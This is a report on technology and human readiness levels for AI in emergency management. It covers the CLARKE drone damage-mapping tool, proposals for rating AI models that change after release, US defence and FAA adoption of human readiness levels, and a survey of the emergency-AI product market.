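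But it did test how the model behaves where there is no damage. The training data has no complete image map without damage, because crews normally fly where they expect to find some. A tool that reports damage where there is none would pull crews away from people who need them, and the road model's weakness showed only because the roads were undamaged. The good results in Missouri cover 117 buildings, few of them damaged, so they show mainly that the building model doesn't mark undamaged buildings as damaged in unfamiliar terrain. The developers take them as a sign that it should do well in new places. However, the model used after Debby did poorly on images from the mountains of Pennsylvania, and the training data contains no mountains.

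The paper lacks some of the most useful human measurements. Florida State University's *Exercise Objectives* lists the time between a mission's end and the arrival of its data, analysts' confidence in the AI's output, and the clarity of roles in the central unit. The developers write that nobody recorded exact upload times and that participants were satisfied with CLARKE's output. They give no figures for how many participants were satisfied or how satisfied they were, and they don't report whether anyone noticed the bad road labels.

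### Who is fit to check the labels

Manzini and colleagues argue that the check at step 7 needs a data manager skilled in machine learning, not just a casual glance. The Dekle Beach case supports this. The person who stopped the labels there had to know what kind of picture the model was trained on, and to see that a very coarse picture would produce labels that looked normal but were meaningless.

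Other failures take less expertise to spot. Anyone comparing the picture with the labels can see that an outline lies on a lawn, or that a sunny, empty road has the colour for "total damage". A county's own map specialist could catch these after a day of practice with real examples. The strict requirement is right for deciding whether the model suits a new storm, region or camera. It may be too strict for the house-by-house check that follows, though no published test has compared the two kinds of checker.

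The typical local emergency office has at most one full-time employee and is unlikely to have an expert in machine learning. So far members of the research team have done the checking, which the developers call unsustainable. In *Inside the Drone-Powered 'Magic Box' for Emergency Management* (Magill, 2025), Manzini described the system as in "early beta" and said that the team would want to be involved in any deployment. The developers plan to have the software estimate its own uncertainty and warn of unfamiliar conditions, which would help a less expert checker if the warnings prove reliable.

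Edge computing does the opposite, moving the model to a field crew with no expert present. The two aims may be compatible, since a crew could run the model on the full-size image in the field, then send the labels and a shrunken picture to a remote data manager. At Dekle Beach, the trouble came from running the model on the shrunken picture. A person may still be able to use a shrunken picture to check that the outlines sit on the houses, but not to find a few missing roof tiles.

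#### A legal warning

The developers add that using CLARKE without human oversight may amount to negligent misrepresentation, which in American law roughly means carelessly giving someone false information and causing them a loss when they reasonably rely on it. Emergency managers form their own idea of how accurate the labels are. If the developers neither correct that idea nor limit how people use the labels, they may be liable for the harm that follows.

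They are engineers and cite a legal textbook, not a court decision, so their point is a reason to ask a lawyer and not a settled rule. Whatever a court might say, a decision-maker who opens a file from the shared store cannot tell that half the road labels are wrong. An agency could attach to each file the checker's name, the time of the check and the conditions in which the labels are unreliable. It could also leave out the road labels until they improve.

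### Where the two parts stand

None of these papers gives CLARKE a TRL or an HRL. The ratings below are illustrative and based on the published evidence. A proper assessment would need a qualified human systems specialist with access to the team's records. The building and road parts need separate ratings because a single rating would hide the difference between them.

#### Technology readiness

| TRL | Building part | Road part |
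|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Met. The team showed that models can learn damage labels from drone pictures. | Met, in the same way. |
| 4 | Met. Eight designs ran on the team's data, and the best far outscored random labels. | Met. The best design averaged 0.331 for overlap, against 0.135 for random labels. |
| 5 | Met. The tests used real pictures from four disasters that the models had not seen. | Not met. On such pictures the model almost never found partly damaged roads. |
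| 6 | Met, with doubts. The current model handled nine new maps without manual alignment, but faced little damage. | Not met. Most of the flagged road length was sound. |
| 7 | Open. An earlier model worked at two hurricanes, with one set of labels withheld. | Not met. The hurricane evidence is anecdotal, and the exercise contradicts it. |
| 8 and 9 | Not met. The research team still has to run and check the system. | Not met. |

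On this evidence the building part is at TRL 6. An assessor could cite Debby and Helene to argue for 7, but a level applies to a particular design, and the team has since replaced the building model. An assessor could also argue for 5, because a model that scores below the "no damage" rule has not yet been shown to work. The developers call the building part mature and expected Florida to use it in the 2026 hurricane season. A record of its use on real damage that season, including a count of the damaged houses it missed, would do more to settle the level than another exercise.

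The road part of the tool is at TRL 4, although it was used at two hurricanes. Using a technology at a disaster doesn't raise it to level 7 unless it works there.

#### Human readiness

| HRL | Building part | Road part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Met. The team studied how responders drown in pictures and sketched the roles. | Met, in the same way. |
| 3 | Largely met. The damage labels come from a scale that federal agencies helped to shape, but nobody has set a standard for good enough performance. | Largely met. Federal and Texas agencies helped to define the road labels, with the same gap. |
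| 4 | Met. The team revised its output formats after emergency managers struggled with them. | Met. Florida emergency managers tried route maps in tabletop exercises and strongly preferred them. |
| 5 | Partly met. Outside crews took part in a realistic exercise, but the published results contain no data on people's errors or workload. | Not met. Nobody has measured how people cope with so many false alarms. |
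| 6 | Not met. A developer did the data manager's job. | Not met. |
| 7 to 9 | Not met. | Not met. |

Both parts rate HRL 4. The lack of a performance standard is the best argument for a lower rating. The developers found that responders accept more errors when labels come sooner, so no single accuracy figure can be the standard, and they say the field needs new measures. Later tests will have nothing to measure against until someone sets a standard, such as how many destroyed houses a checked map may miss after six hours.

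The data manager's role lowers the building part's rating the most. Drone crews have had training, a full rehearsal and a say in the workflow, and their part alone might deserve a 5 or 6. The emergency managers have had courses and tabletop exercises. But a test with representative users has to include someone like the person who will do step 7 in an ordinary county, and so far one of the system's authors has done it.

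The building part has a readiness gap of 2, which at TRL 6 is very high risk under the draft standard's written rules. The road part has a gap of 0 and a low risk of mismatch because its engineering and human sides are equally unready.

The next test on the human side could need little new work, because the team already has the material. It could give the shrunken Dekle Beach image, the misaligned outlines and the exercise's road maps to map specialists from a dozen counties, mixed in with good results. Each specialist would have as much time as a real response allows, and the team would count the bad maps they approved. If the specialists rejected nearly all of them, the county could staff step 7 itself. If they approved the Dekle Beach labels, the team would have measured evidence for using an expert in machine learning.

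## Adapting the scales to AI that changes after release

CLARKE's developers replaced its building model within two years of using it at Hurricane Debby. Under the HRL draft, an upgraded tool starts again at level 1 and goes through a shorter second pass. That suits a helmet display that gets new optics every few years, but a supplier of dispatch software may change its model several times a year without altering anything on the screen, and no emergency service could work through the whole scale each time. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to adapt the scales to AI, but they disagree about what to rate and how far back on the scale a changed tool should go.

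### Why a rating goes out of date

An AI model may work less well in a place that its training data doesn't represent, as an earlier CLARKE model did in the mountains of Pennsylvania. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example from a NASA project that records meteors with hundreds of ordinary security cameras. Its software has to tell meteors from aeroplanes, clouds and the shining eyes of cats looking into the lens. At the stations in Australia and New Zealand, it also mistook fireflies and other insects for meteors.

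Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while an AI system's failures depend on the context and are hard to anticipate. A single successful field trial, which may be enough for TRL 7, can therefore leave weak points undetected.

In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) warn that retraining can change a model's behaviour unpredictably and make its output harder to interpret, which reduces users' trust. Programmers normally limit this risk by changing one part of a system at a time. Lavin and colleagues note that this often isn't feasible with machine learning, because a change to one part affects the others.

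Performance can also change without any update to the model. Lavin and colleagues describe software for detecting cancer in slides of brain tissue. If pathologists start using it mainly for slides they find difficult, the slides it receives no longer resemble its training data.

A single readiness level can be misleading from the start for a general-purpose model. The same language model might be ready to draft press releases but still be a proof of concept for translating a frightened caller's dialect. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a paper on rating AI readiness automatically, cites a 2020 European Commission study that plotted readiness against generality and found that only narrow applications reached the high levels. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, but a rating still needs to specify the uses it covers. *RAIL* therefore judges a tool against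 the claims in its description. If a supplier says that its program summarises any emergency call but has tested it only on medical calls in English, the rating depends on how well those tests support the broader claim.

A useful rating therefore has to name the tool, the task, the group of users and the version.

### What to check besides the software

Yalim and Handley keep the nine human readiness levels but split each level's exit criteria into a technical check on the model or its data and a social check on how people will use it. A tool must pass both to leave a level. Their example is a model that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs to do first. Without it, engineers, technicians and managers read large numbers of failure records, and their rankings depend on each person's experience.

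| HRL | Technical check | Social check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the maintenance records and failure reports the model will need. | Study the staff's roles, how they interpret records and how well they handle AI tools. |
| 2 | Collect, label and clean the records. | Choose design guidelines and sketch a screen that makes the output clear. |
| 3 | Pick candidate models and design experiments to compare them. | Decide how the tool should tell staff that a job is urgent. |
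| 4 | Train and tune the model until it meets its targets. | Have staff try parts of the job with an early prototype. |
| 5 | Compare the model's output with experts' judgements in a simulated setting. | Have staff rank simulated jobs with a more realistic prototype. |
| 6 | Connect the model to the work-order system and confirm that it affects the rankings correctly. | Test the connected tool with staff on routine jobs and emergencies. |
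| 7 | Measure accuracy, false alarms and missed cases on live records. | Have staff use the final version in the live setting. |
| 8 | Set up monitoring, with alerts when performance drops and a way to retrain the model. | Test the tool in real operations, across the full range of jobs. |
| 9 | Keep evaluating the tool and audit its rankings for bias. | Review privacy, fairness and transparency. |

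A tool must pass both checks to move up a level. At level 5, for example, a model that agrees with the experts still can't move up if staff misread its scores. The two checks overlap at level 9, where both deal with fairness. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that many of the social criteria, such as whether people trust the tool to the right degree, have no standard measures. They also warn that doing both checks may be impractical for smaller organisations, which would include most local emergency offices.

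Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, look beyond the tool itself. Their AI Readiness Level framework, written for national security agencies, sets minimum standards for deployment in five dimensions:

- alignment, meaning that the system does what its commanders intend
- justified confidence, meaning that test results support people's trust in it
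- governance, meaning rules, oversight and clear responsibility
- data readiness
- human readiness

Vasquez and colleagues applied the framework to hypothetical systems and found that those with high TRLs often fell short in some of its dimensions. Commercially mature systems at TRL 9 could score as low as level 1. Setting a minimum score in each dimension prevents excellent test results from hiding a problem such as a lack of oversight.

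Browne and Bailey's 2025 paper develops the same five dimensions, and it uses "human readiness" to mean how prepared the people are, which the HRL standard excludes. They also abbreviate their measure to HRL, so a buyer has to ask which one a supplier means. Evidence for their measure might include the share of operators who have qualified on the system and how well those operators perform in exercises. Browne and Bailey would allow urgent use of a system that falls partly short if commanders knew about the shortfall and had a plan for it. A low score on a criterion such as alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment.

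*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) rates spacecraft that make some of their own decisions on two scales from 1 to 9, one for technical readiness and one for trust. At trust levels 1 and 2 the designer finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and at levels 3 and 4 a tester does. Levels 5 to 8 require the same judgement from an operator, first in simulation and finally in real operations under a range of conditions, including some known to cause errors. Level 9 requires it from the whole community of operators. High trust in a system with low readiness is a sign of overconfidence, while people may leave a good tool unused if their trust in it is low.

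The trust axis measures acceptance, and operators can accept a tool that is often wrong. In the anchoring experiment described earlier, hurried participants went along with about half of the wrong predictions. Level 9 also requires universal acceptance, so one dispatcher who refuses to accept a tool could keep it at level 8 indefinitely. But the axis does track operators' trust, which a bad update can quickly destroy. Hobbs and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust sharply after an error. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off.

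### When a tool has to move back down

Lavin and colleagues have the most developed rules for returning a system to a lower readiness level. Their Machine Learning TRLs run from 0 to 9 and adapt spacecraft engineering methods to AI. They call a planned return a switchback and regard it as a normal part of development.

Some switchbacks, or returns to a lower level, follow a discovery. For example, a team may find that its image-recognition program needs a better camera than the finished product will have. The program then drops from level 6 to level 3 until the team shows that it works with the product's cheaper camera. Reviewers can also send a part back, often because money or priorities have changed. If anyone changes a part of a system already in use, that part must return to level 7 or lower. At level 7, engineers fit the model into the larger system. The paper also describes a planned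 return from level 9 to level 4, the proof of concept, so a team has some choice about how far back to go.

In a switchback, part of the system returns to an earlier level and must pass the requirements and reviews of every later level again, so retraining the model on new data isn't enough. The rest of the system can carry on. When the meteor project's team wanted to develop a promising new training method further, it sent the method back to level 7 without delaying the release. But a team shouldn't switch back to a level it never completed, so a county that buys a finished product can repeat the late tests but depends on the supplier for anything earlier.

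The level 7 rule covers every change, which makes it clear but potentially expensive. Yalim and Handley call for a new assessment after each "significant update" and admit that what counts as significant is subjective. Browne and Bailey's trigger is a new kind of failure in the field. This works as a backstop, but a dispatcher may already have encountered the failure during a real emergency. Hobbs and colleagues require continuous monitoring at level 9, especially for systems that keep adapting, but none of their level definitions includes a rule for lowering a rating.

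Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* for checking safety throughout a system's life, because designers' assumptions about how people will interact with it often prove wrong. A failed assumption could trigger a reassessment. If a dispatch centre approved a tool on the assumption that dispatchers reread the transcript before sending a crew, a supervisor could check every month whether they still do. A common threshold may come later. In HFES's *Proposed Standard* for testing human-AI systems, a working group plans to organise tests along the human readiness levels, but it had only an initial outline at that point.

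### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under Lavin and colleagues' rules, the review panel grows as the technology matures. The head of the laboratory reviews level 0 alone, engineers from outside the research team join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Browne and Bailey prefer an independent evaluation team, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own work.

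Vasquez and colleagues give the job to software. RAIL reads a written description of an AI project and rates it on a nine-level scale. One language-model agent finds the most realistic setting in which the project's authors have shown that it works, and proposes a level, ℓ. Six other agents each look for one kind of gap, in the definition of the task, the availability, quality or legality of the data, the use of expert knowledge, or the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each agent sets a cap of 9 if it finds no gap, or 6 or 4 if it finds one. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest value:

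level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, …, c₆, ρ)

Here c₁ to c₆ are the six caps, and ρ is 7 if the project is in a regulated field and has no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A final agent reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it. RAIL lowered one project, on detecting tomatoes, from 5 to 4 because an agent found that the author had admitted the real test images were unevenly spread across the categories.

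Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. No expert had rated the theses, so RAIL's accuracy remains unknown. Its ratings averaged 4.5. A single language model using the same scale averaged 4.7 and differed from RAIL by one level on two theses. With a version of the TRL scale adapted to AI, the single model averaged 6.2. Vasquez and colleagues argue that 6.2 is too high, since student projects rarely come close to deployment. They are probably right, but this doesn't show that 4.5 is correct, and RAIL's rules lower its ratings whenever the evidence is unclear.

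RAIL could not replace a human readiness assessment, because none of its agents checks how users cope with the tool. It also assumes there is no gap if the description doesn't mention one, so a supplier who admits to poor data gets a cap they could have avoided by leaving the subject out. An HRL assessor needs written evidence for every "yes", so an omission counts against the supplier.

| Proposal | What it rates | Who rates | What triggers a new rating | Tests so far |
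|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part HRL checks (Yalim and Handley) | The model and its fit with users, at nine levels | People with expertise in AI and in human factors | A "significant update", with no agreed threshold | One worked example without measurements |
| Machine Learning TRLs (Lavin and colleagues) | Models, data pipelines and software, from 0 to 9 | Review panels that widen at higher levels | Any change to a part in use | The developers' own projects, with no comparison group |
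| AI Readiness Level framework (Browne and colleagues; Browne and Bailey) | The system, its data, its oversight and its people, in five dimensions | Ideally an independent team | A new kind of failure in use | Hypothetical systems |
| Space Trusted Autonomy levels (Hobbs and colleagues) | Technical readiness and trust, each from 1 to 9 | For trust, designers, then testers, then operators | No rule in the level definitions | A hypothetical spacecraft docking |
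| RAIL (Vasquez and colleagues) | A written description of an AI project, from 1 to 9 | Eight language-model agents and a fixed formula | Rework of a system already in use | Ten theses with no expert ratings |

### A new model in a dispatch-summary tool

Suppose a dispatch centre uses a tool that writes a three-line summary of each emergency call. The tool is at HRL 8 when the supplier replaces its language model without changing the interface.

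When a caller's address was unclear, the old model left the address line blank, and dispatchers learned to ask again. The new model fills in its best guess. On 1,000 recorded calls, the old model gave 930 correct addresses, 60 blanks and 10 wrong addresses. The new model gets 40 of the 60 unclear addresses right and 20 wrong, for a total of 970 correct and 30 wrong. The supplier can truthfully report that accuracy has risen from 93% to 97%, but the number of calls that could send a crew to the wrong street has tripled from 10 to 30.

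The proposals lead to quite different amounts of retesting. Where they have no explicit rule, the table applies their definitions to this case.

| Proposal | What the centre and supplier would repeat | Would this reveal the lost blanks? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part HRL checks | Levels 3 to 8, because choosing a model belongs to level 3. They would also confirm that levels 1 and 2 still hold. | Probably, when dispatchers work with the new summaries at level 5 |
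| Machine Learning TRLs | Levels 7 and 8 at least, then the regular reviews at level 9 | Only if someone has written a test that counts a wrong address as worse than a blank |
| AI Readiness Level framework | No numbered levels. They would rerun the performance tests and check the dispatchers' training again. | Possibly, if the assessors ask what dispatchers believe a blank means |
| Space Trusted Autonomy levels | Trust levels 1 to 8, because no designer, tester or operator has yet accepted the new model, and technical levels 7 and 8 | Probably, once operators see the summaries at trust level 5 |
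| RAIL | Everything above the new model's own level, which would be about 5 if the supplier has tested it only on real recorded calls | No, because RAIL doesn't examine users |

Lavin and colleagues recommend running a new model in shadow mode, in which it processes live data but nobody acts on its output. This can safely reveal technical faults, but it can't show how dispatchers respond to a wrong address reported with high confidence, because they never see one.

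*Applying the HRL Scale to Human-Machine Teaming* (See, 2020) lists a sample question for each level, and the centre could restart at the first level where the answer has changed. The level 1 question is whether specialists are identifying the situations in which people will use the tool. That answer is the same, because the situations haven't changed. The level 3 question is whether they have evaluated possible ways to divide the work between people and machine. That answer has changed, because the tool now resolves unclear addresses, which the dispatcher used to do. The centre might need only an afternoon for levels 3 and 4, to write down that the tool must leave unclear addresses blank or mark them as guesses. The expensive tests with dispatchers start at level 5.

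Not every update needs this much work. The supplier could run both models on the same 1,000 calls, and a few dispatchers could read the pairs of summaries that differ. If none of the differences would change what the dispatchers do, repeating levels 7 and 8 would be a reasonable minimum. Even if they find no harmful difference in 1,000 calls, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A centre that takes 200 calls a night could then get a bad summary roughly every second night, so the monitoring at level 9 would have to continue.

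Updates may still arrive faster than the centre can test them. If a supplier releases a new model every month and the tests from level 5 to level 8 take six weeks, the tool never gets back to HRL 8. The centre could ask for a fixed version throughout the storm season and the right to return to the old model. It could also introduce each new version gradually, as NASA did with AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a Mars rover's instruments. According to Hobbs and colleagues, operators first let AEGIS plan more and more of the steps without carrying them out, and allowed it to act only once they had confidence in its plans. On quiet shifts, the centre could show dispatchers the new summaries beside the old ones before switching over.

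### The loss of a shared number

The adapted scales fit AI better, but they weaken the shared vocabulary that makes TRLs useful. Three medical reviews, for example, define the levels differently. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, which rates studies on a TRL scale adapted to machine learning, puts a pilot deployment at level 7 and routine use in one institution at level 8. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* puts a pilot at level 6 and a clinical trial at level 8. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* puts prototypes in operating rooms at levels 6 and 7 and routine use at levels 8 and 9. Each version is sensible for its own field, but of two tools rated level 8, one may be in daily use by doctors while the other is still on trial.

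The scales proposed for AI add to the confusion. Vasquez and colleagues match level 4 on the Machine Learning scale to level 5 on the ordinary TRL scale. They also abbreviate their own scale to AIRL, which Browne and colleagues use for a different scale.

Yalim and Handley's two-part check has a less obvious drawback. It sets a tool's HRL to the lower of two levels, T for the technical side and S for the social side. When the social side lags, the readiness gap still shows it. But if an update breaks the model while the work on the users' side remains sound, the TRL and HRL fall together and the gap stays at 0. A manager who sees the HRL drop from 8 to 4 can't tell from that alone whether dispatchers are struggling or the model has become less accurate. Recording T and S separately would avoid this, though the result would look much like the existing pair of ratings.

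The best compromise for an emergency service is probably to keep the standard TRL and HRL as the main ratings and use the newer proposals as checklists for the evidence behind them. Each rating would carry a label, such as "TRL 8, HRL 8: summaries of English-language calls, trained dispatchers, one centre, model version 4, tested in March". When the supplier moves to version 5, anyone can see that the label no longer matches the tool, without knowing how the model works.

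The label is useful only if the centre knows when the version changes. Many AI tools run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can update them without any action from the customer. To keep its ratings meaningful, a county therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce every model change in advance.

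## Who uses the scales

A single county has little power to get a clause about model changes into a supplier's contract. It would have more if large buyers already expected suppliers to report readiness ratings. The Pentagon has long expected suppliers to report TRLs, but HRLs have many more supporters than published ratings.

Using a scale can mean four things: an organisation endorses it, a rule requires it, a programme reports its ratings, or a manager decides something differently because of a rating. US defence has endorsed TRLs and written the idea behind them into law through the Milestone B check. The HRL scale has several endorsements, one disputed rule and a few reported ratings.

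### What the 2025 defence act requires

Every year the US Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and approves spending. Accounts differ on what Congress told the Pentagon to do about HRLs in the act for 2025.

The most detailed text is the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee put forward in July 2024. Section 244 would have required the Secretary of Defense to start a review of the HRL standard within 90 days, to determine whether any of its material "can and should be incorporated or referenced" in the department's procedures. As part of the review, the department would have made a "preliminary mapping" of its human readiness levels against the TRLs of its major programmes. It would also have briefed the armed services committees of both houses on its progress within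 180 days. The section would not have required any programme to obtain an HRL, and the department could have completed the review by deciding not to adopt any of the standard's material.

The *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) became law on 23 December 2024. It was H.R. 5009, a different bill from the committee's, so its wording may differ. HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025) describes the act as requiring a review of the standard and a report on the HRL of every major programme. Three months later, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2025) went much further, writing that the act mandates incorporating HRLs into "all programs of record", meaning every programme with its own place in the defence budget.

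The narrower reading has better support. HFES publishes the standard and had lobbied on human factors in defence for years, so it had good reason to announce a full mandate if Congress had passed one, but it claimed only a review and a report. HFES also quotes the act's stated purpose, "in order to enhance safety in relation to human factors", and the same words appear in the Senate committee's section 244, which suggests that the section survived largely intact. GTRI quotes nothing from the act, and in the same article it offers to help programme managers comply. A contractor whose obligations depend on the answer should still read the enacted provision.

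Even under the narrower reading, the department needed human readiness levels (HRLs) for its major programmes to map against TRLs, and those ratings hardly existed. Austrian's team had found no large purchase that used the scale from the start. Someone would have had to rate the programmes first or estimate the ratings from old test reports. Estimates made that way are much weaker evidence than ratings that specialists reach during development.

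### Adoption in August 2025

The Department of Defense adopted the HRL standard on 1 August 2025. According to its announcement, programmes can apply the scale within the engineering and human systems integration processes they already follow. The announcement sets no deadline, includes no programme ratings and doesn't name any programme that must comply. It doesn't mention the 2025 act, though the timing is consistent with a link. If the enacted law kept the Senate committee's deadlines, the briefing to Congress was due by 21 June, six weeks before the announcement.

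The Pentagon's adoption of the scale is therefore an endorsement, although one that carries more weight than most. Judi See, one of the scale's leading advocates, told Censer that "a whole slew" of contractors would now follow because the scale would appear in their contracts. That is a prediction, but contracts are the right place to look, because a contract clause, unlike the announcement, binds a supplier. Counting the defence contracts that require an HRL would measure use far better than counting the organisations that speak well of the scale.

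The announcement presents the Army as the service furthest ahead, and See calls it "our poster child". The department cites the work of Pamela Savage-Knepshield, an Army human factors engineer who wants software simple enough that soldiers don't have to memorise what the buttons mean. The announcement describes her design process as aligning with the HRL scale, which is a weaker claim than a reported rating. The magazine article it cites is about AFATDS, the Army's field artillery software, which Austrian and colleagues list among past cases in which the technology got ahead of its human readiness.

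### Two ratings from an Army programme

The Army has real ratings for a related program, Precision Fires-Dismounted, which runs on a handheld device and lets soldiers on foot send and receive artillery messages over standard military radios. Handley and colleagues, including See and Savage-Knepshield, report that the program's team applied the whole scale to it and that it is at HRL 9. The Army was still issuing it to units at the time, and the team had begun surveying soldiers who had used it for more than six months.

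A newer version adds soldiers who work from inside a vehicle. The team restarted this version at HRL 1 because the hardware, the users' roles and their tasks were different, and it had reached HRL 5 when the paper appeared. Both versions have the same basic screens, so the team reused much of its earlier work and marked which steps in its old usage scenarios still applied. Some steps differ because, for example, a soldier on foot may carry a handheld laser range finder, while some vehicles have one built in. The team also drew on the first version's safety analysis.

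#### Did a rating change anything?

Handley and colleagues credit the scale with one early design change. HRL 1 includes a question about whether anyone has done basic research on the people who will use the system. To answer it, the team studied how the Army selects and trains its fire support specialists, and noted that they learn to operate laser range finders and targeting devices. The designers then looked for ways to connect those devices to the software automatically. Handley and colleagues argue that without the scale, the designers would have considered this later or perhaps never.

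A written question at the start of a project can plausibly make somebody look up what users carry before the engineers have fixed the connections. But this human factors team was very capable and might have looked it up anyway, and there is no similar Army program built without the scale to compare it with. A question on the list changed the design, and the rating of 1 or 5 played no part. The scale's developers promote it to managers mainly as a number, so a better test of that purpose would be whether a manager delays a release or moves money because an HRL is too low.

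A manager who saw only the program's HRL 5 rating would not know about the usability issues the team had listed. In the latest usability test of the vehicle version, the team found 13 issues that missed its target. For example, soldiers could not work out how to save a frequently used message as a favourite, and some suggested putting a star beside each message.

The team reasoned that trained soldiers should complete critical tasks at the first attempt 85% of the time, so it set its target at 85%. But it counted an issue when fewer than 85% of the soldiers gave a task one of the top two marks for ease of use. A soldier can find a task easy and still do it wrong, for instance by sending the wrong target location without noticing. The team also set time limits for some tasks, which is closer to the objective measurement that the draft standard emphasises from level 6.

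Soldiers gain from this work whether or not the rating is exact. While testing the older version, the team found that soldiers had serious trouble setting up and repairing digital connections, so the designers gave them a single button to correct wrong settings. In another exercise, soldiers could not set up the routing lists the scenario required, which exposed a gap in the training. An emergency service could find the same kinds of problem in a dispatch program by testing it with a few dispatchers and a realistic script.

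### Air traffic control: a plan without a rating

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has studied HRLs in more detail than any other civilian agency in these sources, but the published work does not rate any system. Austrian and colleagues, funded by the FAA, asked whether the agency's purchasing process already produces the evidence needed to assign an HRL. If it did, the agency could add the scale without changing the process.

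The team checked 99 FAA policies, templates and guides against the standard's 100 evaluation questions and found 45 documents in which someone might record information about human performance. For 91 of the questions, at least one of these documents had a suitable place for the answer. Six of the other nine concern living conditions and survival, which matter on a warship but don't apply to air traffic systems.

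The three remaining questions have no counterpart in the FAA's documents. One, at level 8, is whether specialists have updated the task analysis with the production system in real operations. The other two, at level 9, are whether anyone is evaluating how possible upgrades or changes in operations would affect users. Austrian and colleagues argue that these questions fall outside the purpose of a development process, and that the agency deals with them by other means. This may be fine for a radar display that stays the same for ten years, but the questions are among the most important on the list for an AI tool whose supplier replaces the model every few months. An agency that copied the FAA's approach would need to find out who answers them.

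Most of the matching documents were templates, so the study shows that a programme could record its human factors evidence in FAA paperwork, but not how often programmes do. The team proposed trying the scale on past programmes and then on live ones. See told Censer that the FAA had been doing extensive research on how the scale fits its processes, and that NASA had started to think about incorporating it. Both agencies were still considering it.

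The 14 retrospective cases that Austrian's team collected are also less solid evidence than they might seem. They include the Stinger missile, a motor lifeboat, the control station for the Predator drone and an emergency lighting system. Two others, the helmet-mounted display and its upgrade, appear to be the draft standard's own examples. A researcher who looks back at a failed design already knows which human problem made it fail, and can easily conclude that using the scale would have revealed that problem.

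### AI research: outsiders assign the levels

The people who rate AI systems usually had no part in building them. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on people using AI in fields such as healthcare, aviation and energy, where a failure can kill people. Three of its four authors work at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company. They searched four large databases, and three reviewers read each article separately before comparing their conclusions.

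The reviewers also looked at how mature each system was, because maturity affects who encounters a system and where. Reportedly, none of the articles gave a TRL for its system, so the reviewers assigned the levels themselves. They are said to have placed 11 of 24 systems at TRL 4 and none at TRL 7. If those counts are right, nearly half of the systems had not progressed beyond the laboratory.

The missing ratings make the research harder to apply. Suppose a study finds that radiologists trusted an AI system too much. A hospital would read that finding differently if the system was a laboratory prototype with obvious faults than if it was a finished product. When the developers don't state the level, readers have to work it out from the description of the test, as the reviewers did, and may reach different answers.

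The human side of these studies was also limited. Bach and colleagues found that researchers mostly measured people's perceptions, trust and attitudes, and they add that developers rarely involve users while building AI systems. Measures of trust would help a team at the early human readiness levels, but at the later levels specialists have to see whether people complete their tasks.

These counts are from 2023, and many AI systems have since gone into everyday use, so a new count would probably show more systems at high levels. Outsiders still tend to do the rating, though, as in the review of AI in deep brain stimulation.

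### What a buyer of emergency AI can find out

Research articles describe people using immature systems, while the emergency management market has many finished products but very little public evidence about the people who use them.

The broadest survey of that market is *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they used language models, company databases, structured web searches, conference exhibitor lists and recommendations to find 1,892 candidate products. Removing duplicates and products outside the study's scope left 1,179 products from 717 companies. They sorted these into 45 areas of emergency work, such as alerting the public or managing debris, and used language models to collect each product's features from public sources. Automated tools and human reviewers then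 checked the results.

Just over half of the products (53%) support the response to a disaster, 36% support recovery and only 12% support preparation. Each of the 45 areas has at least nine products. Here is what public sources offer a buyer who wants to judge one of them:

| A buyer's question | What Jensen and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Has anyone used it for real? | Most products have documented use at several sites or in several countries. |
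| Did the company design it for emergency work? | About half are purpose-built for emergency management or have a record of use in it. More than 40% are general-purpose products. |
| Does it work by itself? | One product in five needs another product in order to function. |
| Who helps at three in the morning? | 68% of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical help, though most offer help with learning the product. |
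| Can the company prove that it governs its AI properly? | Proof that a buyer can verify is rare. |
| What does it cost? | Most companies publish no prices, and the researchers could not assemble reliable figures. |

The first answer comes closest to a TRL, since levels 7 to 9 depend on real operations. It is still weak evidence, because a customer list shows that people bought the product but little about how it performed. CLARKE's road model had been used at two hurricanes before an exercise showed that most of the damage it flagged was false. A buyer could ask one of the listed customers how often staff open the product in a normal week, and whether they opened it during their last emergency.

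The study has even less information on human readiness. It did not rank or evaluate products, or observe how they perform or which agencies use them. A careful buyer could roughly guess a product's technology readiness level (TRL) from public information, but would need the supplier's user tests to guess its human readiness level (HRL), and few brochures describe those tests.

General-purpose products make this worse. They account for more than 40% of the 1,179 products, or over 470, and companies designed them without emergency managers in mind. Even a supplier with excellent tests on office workers would have to test its product again with dispatchers or shelter staff.

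The study's summary uses "readiness" to mean readiness for adoption, which depends on factors such as funding, staffing, IT skills and purchasing rules. It mentions neither TRLs nor HRLs. Jensen and colleagues conclude that most state and local emergency management offices are at the earliest stages of adopting AI, and that the larger and better-funded ones are ahead. An office at the earliest stages is unlikely to have anyone who could ask a supplier for an HRL or judge the answer.

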